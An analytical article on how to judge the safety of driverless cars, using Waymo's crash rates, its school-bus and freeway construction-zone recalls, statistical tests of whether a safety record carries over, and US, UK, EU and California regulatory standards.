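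That reduction calls for some caution because it comes from recorded drives, in which other road users cannot react to the car. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 versions of an end-to-end model, saved at different points in training, and found that versions with better collision scores on recordings tended to drive worse in closed-loop simulation. The paper suggests that the lack of reactions may explain the mismatch.

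Even when a network lists a pedestrian, its planned path may depend on other information about her or on something else in the picture. Testers can check this by rendering the street with and without the woman in the dark coat and comparing the two paths, or by moving her closer until the path changes. They can also measure how long the car takes to start braking after she steps off the kerb. That delay combines the errors of detection, prediction and planning. It can replace the sensors' detection distance in a calculation like that of Werling and colleagues, so part of the build-up method still applies. The saving from redundancy is lost unless the car has a second system that can detect her and brake on its own.

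### A prediction that could fail

The two camps expect different things when a detector improves, and a company with a large fleet could test which is right. Before releasing a new version, it would publish the change in the detector's errors and the change in hard braking and injury crashes that it calculates from them. If it predicts 30% fewer events, it must drive the old version far enough to record about 117 events, and the new version the same distance, to have an 80% chance of confirming any reduction at 95% confidence. If hard braking occurs every 2,000 miles, the test takes 234,000 miles per version. For injury crashes at Waymo's current rate, it would take about 175 million miles per version, or ten months of driving for Waymo's fleet.

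One correct prediction could be luck, and other changes in the same release could make a wrong prediction look right. If the predictions held over several releases and for separate types of crash, engineers would have good reason to use component errors as evidence about crashes. If detectors kept improving but crash rates didn't follow the predictions, engineers would have to rely on tests of the whole vehicle. BMW, Waymo and other operators may already have the data to compare predicted and actual crash rates, but none of the work described here includes that comparison.

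## Does a safety record survive new software and new roads?

Waymo's fleet drove its 271.3 million miles on many versions of its software, most of which are no longer in use. Engineers disagree about how much they can infer from that total about the next version's safety, or about safety in a new city. Some treat the record as evidence about the company, because much the same people, tests and release criteria produced every version. They argue that if a long run of versions drove safely, the next one probably will too. Others reply that retraining can change a network's behaviour in any situation, and that miles on one kind of road are weak evidence about safety on another. In the formal method for reusing evidence, the two sides disagree about the size of s, the confidence that the failure rate has not risen.

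### What one release can show by itself

In June 2026, Waymo put its driving at more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a release that stays in service for six weeks gathers 24 million miles. If it has no serious crash in that time, the zero-failure formula rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above

3 / 24 = 0.125 serious crashes per million miles.

Six weeks without a serious crash would rule out rates above 0.125 per million miles, which is 40% below the human rate of 0.21. That is good evidence that the release has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but poor evidence that it is as safe as its predecessors, which had about 0.011 per million miles. A release with five times that rate would still have a 27% chance of going six weeks without a serious crash. For fatal crashes, a clean record over the same six weeks would rule out only rates above 12.5 per 100 million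 miles, nearly six times the human rate.

Injury crashes give a faster answer. At Waymo's usual rate, a release should have about 16 of them in six weeks. If engineers raise the alarm at 24, they will have a false alarm with about 4% of releases. They will catch 94% of releases that double the injury rate, but only 21% of those that raise it by a quarter. The next release will often be due just as the six weeks end.

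No company can therefore approve each release based on that release's crash count, so every company that updates its cars has to rely to some extent on its earlier record. Waymo's recalls since 2025 provide some evidence of how safe this is.

### A release that sent cars past school buses

In US law, a recall begins with a formal notice that a product has a safety defect. Waymo owns its cars and updates their software itself, so it has often repaired the whole fleet before filing the notice. Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault in how its cars behaved around school buses. US drivers have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing.

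Waymo's software already included features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. On 20 August 2025, the company issued a release that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions, and it deployed the release broadly in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

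Engineers call this a regression fault, in which a change breaks something that used to work. The fault, present in all 3,067 cars running the software, came from the combination of new predictions and an old feature, so a test of either one alone could have missed it. Waymo had not introduced a new rule about buses, and the new predictions may well have been better on average.

In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo's field monitoring recorded the event, but the company only later recognised it as the first of a series. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which cars were passing stopped school buses, and found the cause. The rise suggests that cars had also passed some before August. On 30 October, an internal committee decided to issue a hotfix, an urgent update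 outside the normal release schedule. Waymo validated the hotfix and rolled it out between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event.

By then the fault had led to 12 traffic citations but no collisions, so a crash count would not have revealed it, however many miles the fleet had driven. NHTSA had also started investigating on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

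### Incidents after the repair

The problem continued after the November update. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the Austin school district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded another six. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it would stop driving when Austin's pupils were travelling, as the district had requested. The 19 violations and the 12 citations are separate counts that probably overlap, so adding them would probably count some violations twice.

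One later case had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car sent remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

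The hotfix stopped cars from prioritising traffic flow over a school bus. It could not prevent an employee from giving the wrong answer, so the January case is not evidence that the hotfix failed. The case does show that the car needed remote help with a plainly marked bus in clear daylight, and that this help made things worse. The safety of children at the kerb therefore depends on the remote staff as well as the detector.

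NHTSA found that most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted happened after Waymo completed its software fix. In November 2026, it opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has judged the fix inadequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total count is confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

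"Most" is hard to interpret without the total. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete. Roughly 35 weeks of school followed before NHTSA opened the query, and the fleet was growing. If half the incidents had come after the repair, the weekly rate would have fallen to about a quarter of what it was before. So if slightly more than half came after the repair, it could still have removed most of the fault, whereas a 95% share would mean it had removed little or nothing.

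### Thirteen entries on three dates

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Within six months, its cars had driven into closed construction zones 13 times.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 entries into construction zones by Waymo cars. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into pre-planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began updating the software on 16 June and resuming freeway trips on 25 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, give the zones more weight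 against other hazards, and slow down in them. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that nobody was hurt in any of the 13 entries.

Because the cars share their software, 13 entries on three dates provide much less evidence than 13 independent trials would, which makes a repair hard to confirm. At the rate of three such dates in about 26 weeks of public freeway service, the fleet would average 1.6 more in the 14 weeks between 25 June and 1 October. Even without a repair, it would have had about a 20% chance of getting through those weeks with none.

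By autumn, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. The last three entries therefore came three days after a further attempt at a repair. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates these three entries, on Route 101, to 5 November, which would put them before the update, but the recall documents give 9 November.

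California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, which the department called an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The department also cited a car that appeared to try to get round a police traffic break, in which officers slow all the lanes at once. It noted that these incidents came after the corrections that followed the events of May, and it will lift the ban when Waymo shows that a correction has worked. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had allowed it (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November, Waymo filed a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 cars, with no software remedy yet.

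### Did the same fault return?

Waymo attributed the spring events to some cars failing to recognise the construction zone and some giving too much priority to avoiding another hazard. The November filing, as Wilkins quotes it, describes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. It mentions recognition but not priority, so the June update may have dealt with the priority error.

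It is still uncertain whether the two recalls involve the same problem. A closed lane is not always a construction zone, and the November recall includes Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not. Without an account of each event, outsiders cannot tell whether the update failed to fix the original weakness or whether the cars failed at kinds of closure that the update did not cover. In either case, the decision to resume in June rested on evidence that did not predict the autumn failures.

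Two earlier recalls are useful for comparison with these. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns an empty car that came to deep water on a 40 mph road in April 2026. The car detected the flood and slowed down, but still drove in.

| Behaviour | Software that Waymo recalled | Reported events | First remedy |
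|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | March 2022 to November 2024 | 16 collisions | Software update |
| Passing stopped school buses | August to November 2025 | 12 citations | Software update |
| Driving into floods on faster roads | March 2022 to April 2026 | 1 | No driving where and when the risk is high |
| Entering freeway construction zones | March 2022 to May 2026 | 13 entries | Software update |
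| Entering closed freeway lanes | Fifth and sixth generations | 11 entries | No freeway driving |

Only the school-bus fault began with a particular release. For gates, floods and construction zones, Waymo recalled every version since March 2022, which suggests that the weakness had been there all along but only showed up when a car met the right conditions. In this small sample, new roads and conditions have exposed more faults than new software has created. But the sample is biased because it excludes regressions that engineers caught in testing and those that nobody noticed.

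Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, over how its cars behave at intersections where a police officer directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car obeyed an officer's signals, then briefly lost sight of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had already completed the repair for this problem on 6 November.

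### The crash record in new cities

However, Waymo's crash rate has hardly changed as its fleet has changed. By March 2026, Waymo had merged its service areas around San Francisco, started serving airports and driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a new city in its comparison. Its injury crash rate in Atlanta was 86% below the human benchmark. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said the consistency across locations helps support Waymo's conclusions.

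A simple calculation shows how consistent the results are. If Waymo's cars had the same underlying injury rate in all five cities, each city's count would differ from its expected value only by chance. Statisticians measure the total discrepancy with

D = sum over cities of (actual count − expected count)² / expected count.

Waymo's rates through June 2026 correspond to about 52 injury crashes in Phoenix, 55 in the Bay Area, 58 in Los Angeles, 11 in Austin and 7 in Atlanta. At a single rate of 0.67 per million miles, the expected counts would be 62, 56, 45, 14 and 6, in the same order. D is about 6, and chance alone would give a value at least that large almost one time in five. The data are therefore compatible with one Waymo rate for all five cities, although the rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in the worst city as in the best.

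This is the best evidence that a safety record can carry over to a new city. It also suggests that Waymo's injury crash rate per mile carries over better than its percentage reduction relative to human drivers. If Waymo had kept its 82% reduction in Los Angeles, it would have had 0.45 injury crashes per million miles there, about half the actual 0.86.

Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, counts 15 cities with Waymo service. The comparison leaves out ten of them, mostly those where the cars have driven least. Waymo also prepares for each new city with trials on closed courses and then phased testing on public roads. The consistent results therefore reflect this preparation, and a company that skipped it could not use them as evidence of its own safety.

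The published totals are also cumulative, so a single bad release changes them little. Suppose one release had twice the usual injury rate for six weeks at the current mileage. It would add about 16 crashes to a total of 183, and the advantage over human drivers would fall from 82% to a little over 80%. Subtracting one total from a later one shows recent performance more clearly. Waymo's totals for March and June 2026 imply about 28 injury crashes between them, give or take five for rounding, in some 50 million miles. That rate, 0.56 per million miles, is slightly better than the long-run rate. The flooded road and all 13 of the spring freeway entries fell in those three months, but they did not affect the figure because they injured nobody and because the comparison excludes freeways.

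The crash record seems to survive new software and new roads, at least on city streets and for types of crash that are frequent enough to measure. The recalls concern particular situations that make up a tiny share of the miles, so a fleet can become slightly safer on average in the same quarter that it starts driving through roadworks.

### Catching a bad release early

One way companies limit the harm from a bad release is regression testing, which reruns old tests on the new version. It catches only mistakes that the tests cover. The August release would have passed a school-bus test that ended when the car stopped, because the mistake came afterwards. To catch it, the test would have had to run until the bus put away its stop arm.

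Engineers can also run the old and new versions on recorded encounters and look for differences, without first defining the right behaviour. If the new version set off too early at one stopped bus in 50, a thousand recordings of stopped buses would contain about 20 such cases. But a new prediction method changes the car's behaviour slightly almost everywhere, so those 20 may be hard to find among thousands of harmless differences.

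Staged release puts the new version into a small part of the fleet first. If 5% of Waymo's cars ran it for a week, they would cover 200,000 miles. Engineers would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of any type of event that occurs once every 67,000 miles or more often. They would expect only 0.13 injury crashes, so they have to watch milder signs such as hard braking. If hard braking occurs once every 2,000 miles, they would see about 100 cases that week, enough to detect a doubling. The trial also has to include the right conditions, since one held in July, for example, would include hardly any school buses.

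The best comparison would randomly assign cars to the old and new versions in the same city and the same week, so that weather, traffic and roadworks would affect both groups equally. Suppose the groups drive the same distance and pass 30 stopped buses between them. If the versions are equally good, there is only a 2% chance that the new one accounts for 21 or more of those failures.

When a new version repairs a fault, staging its release leaves the fault in the cars still waiting for it. Waymo took 12 days to deploy the school-bus hotfix to the whole fleet, and the last of the 12 citations was on 14 November, three days before the deployment finished. Rolling out repairs faster leaves less time to find out whether they work.

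Field monitoring has to catch the faults that earlier checks miss. In the school-bus case, it recorded the first known event within about a week of the broad deployment, but 38 days passed before the decision to issue a hotfix. A single car passing a bus looks like an isolated mistake. To see the pattern, someone has to divide the number of such events by the number of buses the cars have met, for each software version. Monitoring can also prompt the operator to narrow the ODD while engineers look for the cause. Waymo did this within a day in the flood case, and more slowly after the first entry into a closed freeway lane. When nobody understands a fault yet, narrowing the ODD is more dependable than updating the software, because a car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane.

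### Counts for each release

Outsiders would need the crashes and miles for each release, divided by city and type of road, to settle how much of a record carries over. They could then apply the same test to releases as to cities. With ten releases of 24 million miles each, D would average 9 if all were equally safe, and would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time. If the true injury rates typically differed from their average by 50%, D would average about 45, and the test would almost certainly detect the difference. If they typically differed by 20%, D would average about 15, and ten releases would probably be too few to detect it. Ten releases at six weeks each would take about 14 months, and the test would have to allow for changes in season and in where the cars drive.

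The crash rate over the first few million miles in new cities is useful for testing whether a safety record holds there. At Waymo's usual rate, the first 5 million miles in one city would produce only three or four injury crashes, but pooling the first 5 million miles from each of ten cities would give about 34. If the early rate were 50% above normal, the pooled data would reveal the increase about 80% of the time.

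Crash counts will not reveal faults like the one with school buses, so for each release the company would also have to publish how many stopped school buses, closed lanes and flooded roads its cars encountered, and how often they responded wrongly. Four mistakes in 200 encounters would be much more serious than four in 20,000, but outsiders currently cannot tell which has happened. As with late detections at dusk, people would have to check a sample of the recordings for encounters that the car missed.

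If the rates varied across releases and new cities by no more than chance would explain, engineers could defend a high value of s for a routine update. They would still need separate evidence for a new type of road. If a few releases turned out much worse than the rest, engineers would have to discount the old record heavily with each new release. Waymo determined the scope of its recalls from its own information about the software on each vehicle, so it should be able to produce most of these counts.

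## Is a low crash rate enough?

Even if Waymo published all these counts, people would disagree about what results would justify keeping its cars on the road. Some would consider 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers enough. Others would also want to know whether the cars still drive past stopped school buses.

The first group applies a standard called positive risk balance: a driverless fleet is acceptable if it causes less harm in total than human drivers would on the same roads. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calculates that total as

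risk = sum over all scenarios of (exposure × probability of a crash × severity of the consequences).

The other standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, ISO 26262's definition of safety. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that car makers usually apply this test to each hazard separately, so a low total risk does not make up for a single hazard that poses an unreasonable risk.

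### The cost of waiting

Supporters of positive risk balance give every victim the same weight, whether a human or a machine was driving. If a safer car stays off the road, some people will die in crashes that it would have avoided, although nobody can identify them.

In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote RAND's 275-million-mile calculation, and David Groves estimated how many such deaths there might be. They modeled 500 possible futures, which differ in how fast people adopt automated cars, how fast the cars improve, how much people travel and how safe other cars become. In one, automated cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold them back until 2040,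 when they are nearly perfect. Drivers then adopt them faster, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting did not save lives over the long term in any of the 500 futures.

These results depend heavily on whether a late launch also delays every later stage of adoption and improvement. Suppose that in their first year automated cars drive 1% of all miles and are 10% safer. They would prevent about 37 of the 37,000 annual deaths. Once they drive 80% of miles and are 90% safer, they would prevent about 27,000 a year, even without growth in traffic. If launching a year late sets every later stage back by a year, about 27,000 more people would die by 2070. If the industry catches up after that year, the number would be closer to 37.

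RAND argues for something nearer the larger figure because cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. That was plausible in 2017, but companies can also learn from supervised driving and simulation. Kalra does not recommend launching as soon as cars beat the average driver. A backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cost the most lives of all, so Kalra puts the right moment somewhere between "just better" and "nearly perfect". (RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a robotics company, Nuro, and says this had no influence on the work.)

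On city streets, Waymo's injury rate is already close to the rate defined as nearly perfect in the model. The harder question now is what to do about a fleet with a very good average and a known fault. If Waymo's cars drove 4 million miles a week and crashed at their past rate, they would have two or three serious crashes a year, compared with about 44 for human drivers over the same distance. A new fault could therefore cause about 40 extra serious crashes a year, and the fleet would still have fewer than human drivers.

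Supporters can reply that the company should repair the fault anyway, but they then need a second rule for how soon it must do so and whether the cars may keep driving until then. One candidate is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, a principle Betschinske and colleagues list alongside positive risk balance as a basis for accepting risk. Under that principle, a company has to consider whether it can feasibly reduce risk further, even if its cars are already safer than human drivers.

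### A limit on each kind of harm

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, want to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. Positive risk balance can be one of them. Others could limit the risk from a particular behaviour, prevent harm from shifting onto vulnerable people, or require the car to obey traffic law. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* similarly calls avoiding extra net harm "table stakes", meaning a minimum requirement.

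Some harms never appear in a crash count. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents hurt someone, but delaying a fire engine can lead to a death far from the car.

Other constraints, such as having to stop at stop signs, could even increase the number of crashes. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that rolls through stop signs when it detects no one else at the junction. This might reduce rear-end collisions, which account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. They expect people to reject such a car anyway, because it would break traffic law by design and could hit a pedestrian it had not detected.

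In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman applies this reasoning to the buses in Austin. A robotaxi fails Koopman's test if a careful and competent person would have handled the same situation more safely. Koopman rejects the defence that nobody was hurt, because the law requires drivers to stop whether or not they would have hit a child. A good overall record is also no defence, in Koopman's view, because no court would accept it from a human driver with dozens of violations. Koopman proposes that Waymo treat stopped school buses as outside its ODD and avoid them until it can prove that the fault is gone, which is a narrower remedy than grounding the fleet.

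Koopman also argues that Waymo's cars were worse than people at this task. The school district had recorded 24 violations by a local fleet of 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars, while roughly 1% of human drivers had been caught. But a robotaxi drives about 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four or five times as far as a private car, so the gap per mile is about threefold rather than twelvefold. Comparing violations per stopped bus encountered would be fairer still, but nobody has published that figure. Koopman's other point is harder to answer. About 98% of ticketed drivers did not get a second ticket, whereas Waymo's violations continued after its repair.

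The more separate limits regulators set, the more likely a fleet is to fail one by chance. If they tested 20 groups of road users independently, each at 95% confidence, a fleet that harmed every group exactly as often as human drivers do would have a 64% chance of failing at least one test. Regulators would therefore need a short list of limits, fixed in advance. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) warns that rules written as if safety meant no risk at all could leave developers legally exposed or keep the technology off the road.

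### Fewer injuries, but more injured pedestrians

The same record can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose human drivers and a driverless fleet each cover 10 million miles in the same city, with these invented results.

| People injured | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 36 | 14 |
| On foot | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 20 |

The fleet halves the total number of people injured, so it has a positive risk balance, but it injures 50% more pedestrians. Someone who counts only the total would welcome 22 fewer injured occupants in exchange for 2 more injured pedestrians, but someone who objects to shifting risk would point out that only the occupants chose the car.

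The second objection also takes much more driving to investigate. If these are the true rates, about 5 million miles would give an 80% chance of confirming that the fleet injures fewer people in total than human drivers do. An equal chance of confirming that it injures more pedestrians would take about 72 million miles. After 10 million miles, six injured pedestrians against an expected four could easily be bad luck, because a fleet that injured pedestrians at the human rate would injure six or more 21% of the time. A regulator could therefore approve the fleet on good evidence that it reduces total injuries long before anyone could confirm that it injures more pedestrians.

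Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would, so its record does not show this pattern for pedestrians as a whole. But the same problem arises for smaller groups, such as road workers or children at bus stops, for whom the expected counts are tiny. Koopman and Widen also note that 11 of the fire department's 74 incidents happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. They acknowledge that it is one of the busiest areas for emergency crews, so the share may reflect where the fire engines were.

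The total also depends on which journeys the fleet replaces. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites transport researcher Todd Litman's figure that drivers die at 10 times the rate of public transport riders. By that figure, robotaxis with a death rate 80% lower than that of human-driven cars would still be twice as dangerous as the buses their passengers might otherwise have taken.

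### Average, sober or careful

Both standards usually compare the car with a human driver, but the choice of driver varies. The average driver is the easiest to measure because the average includes everyone. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions stricter options, such as comparing the car only with unimpaired drivers, or aiming for no crashes that are the car's fault.

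Drunk drivers are involved in about 30% of US road deaths. If they drive 2% of the miles, which is an assumption, everyone else has a death rate of

1.10 × 0.70 / 0.98 = 0.79 per 100 million miles.

A test with no deaths would then take about 380 million miles instead of 272 million, and excluding distracted drivers would lengthen it further. The choice of benchmark matters little for Waymo's serious crashes, because their rate is far below the human average. The result for fatal crashes is already inconclusive, and a stricter benchmark would weaken it further.

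Many people would not accept the average driver as a benchmark. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a survey in which most respondents rated their own driving as above average, and an experiment in which people wanted automated cars to be substantially safer than human drivers.

British law holds drivers to the standard of a "competent and careful" driver. Driving below that standard is careless, and driving far below it is dangerous. The standard applies to conduct in a particular situation, so it doesn't specify a crash rate. To test a car against it, engineers need a model of what such a driver could have done.

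UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, contains a rule of this kind. When another vehicle cuts in after giving enough visible warning, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds.

In the earlier cut-in example, the closing speed was 8.3 m/s, so the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. The car must therefore avoid a vehicle that enters the lane 15 metres ahead, but the rule excuses a collision with one that enters 5 metres ahead. A crash rate counts both collisions equally, whereas a conduct standard treats even one avoidable collision as a failure and disregards unavoidable ones.

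### What regulators require

The main approval systems draw on both standards. A UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026, with a vote planned for June. The draft requires these systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. EU Regulation 2022/1426 suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation but lets manufacturers justify a different measure. Verifying that rate by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph, so in practice a manufacturer has to use other evidence to argue that its system meets the limit.

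The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines the two approaches. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic offences. Parliament passed it in May 2024, and the government planned pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and the full system for the second half of 2027.

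| Rules | Tests before approval | Safety case | Audit | Reports in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN draft of January 2026 | Track and road | Required | Of the company's safety management | Required |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Track and road | Documented safety concept and analysis | Of the company's safety management | Required |
| UK Act of 2024 | Left to later regulations | Left to later regulations | Left to later regulations | Ministers must monitor and report each year |
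| US federal rules | None of driving ability | None | None | Crashes, but not miles |
| California, for cars | 50,000 miles in each test phase | Description required | None announced | Crashes, miles, hard braking, immobilised cars |

US manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal equipment standards, and NHTSA acts afterwards if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. According to Koopman and Widen, the agency has not historically considered a vehicle's net risk balance in these decisions. It also couldn't calculate one from its crash reports, because they omit mileage. IIHS president David Harkey says the current data system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

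Federal policy is moving towards rules on behaviour. In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The administration had already announced that it was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from early 2026, would require companies to prepare a safety case.

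States decide whether driverless cars may operate. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules the agency adopted on 28 April 2026. Before a company applies for commercial deployment, it must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 miles without one. Each phase is too short to establish a crash rate. A car with five times the human injury rate would still have about a 39% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

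The safety case therefore matters more than the test miles. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no overarching standard exists, so companies must describe which standards and methods they used and how their evidence supports the case, though they need not submit all the evidence. The department also dropped its requirement to report every disengagement, having found that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. It now asks for reports of system failures that force a test driver to take over.

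Police can now issue notices to companies when their cars commit moving violations, and the department can restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions. Carrying passengers requires a second approval. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission accepted Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The rules also opened California to driverless heavy trucks, and the Teamsters union is suing to have that part repealed (Teamsters, 2026).

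### An "imminent hazard" without a collision

The freeway order of November 2026 brought the two standards into direct conflict. The department called Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard. According to the Associated Press, a Waymo spokesperson replied that the recent encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, which can be true even if the driving was an imminent hazard.

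The absence of reported injuries is weak evidence that the entries were harmless. The two freeway recalls list 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones, none with a reported injury. Even if the entries had been independent, which they were not, the zero-failure formula would rule out only an injury risk above about 12% per entry. A regulator who waited for injuries before deciding whether the entries were dangerous would leave road workers exposed to the risk in the meantime.

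Supporters of positive risk balance could object that the order sends passengers back to human drivers, who may injure more people on those same freeways. If Waymo's cars were as much safer on freeways as they are on city streets, the order would do serious harm. But Waymo has too few freeway miles for a published comparison, so it has not publicly shown a positive risk balance there. The department's decision was therefore easier to defend on freeways than it would have been on city streets, where the department let the cars keep running.

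Lifting the order also depends on behaviour. Paoletto reports that Waymo must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The company planned to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car. In those tests, it can count correct responses to closed lanes, which takes far fewer miles than measuring a crash rate.

### What more data would settle

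Some of this dispute is about facts. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours, and Waymo declined. Suppose the 200 cars drove 50,000 miles a week in those hours, and human drivers would have taken over all the trips. The measured rates for Austin are 3.25 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.52 for Waymo, so suspending service during those hours would have added about 2.5 injury crashes over an 18-week term. If the cars passed stopped buses 24 times in that term, the suspension would have prevented more injuries than it caused only if more than about one pass in ten injured a child.

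That risk seems unrealistically high, so a plain count of injuries favours Waymo. But the count gives a passenger's bruise the same weight as a child being run over. If one injured child counts as much as 20 ordinary injuries, the threshold falls to about one pass in 200, and Waymo's case is much less clear. The answer could also change if the remedy were to avoid only the known bus routes, since that would add far fewer human-driven miles.

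Waymo could supply the real mileage and the number of buses its cars met, and researchers could estimate the danger of each pass from how close the children were. Surveys could test Koopman's prediction that society will judge robotaxis incident by incident, even if that is not the best way to minimise total harm. None of these data can determine whether a child should count as much as 20 passengers, or whether it matters that the child never agreed to the risk. Waymo decided these questions itself when it declined the district's request, but under California's new rules the state can decide them.
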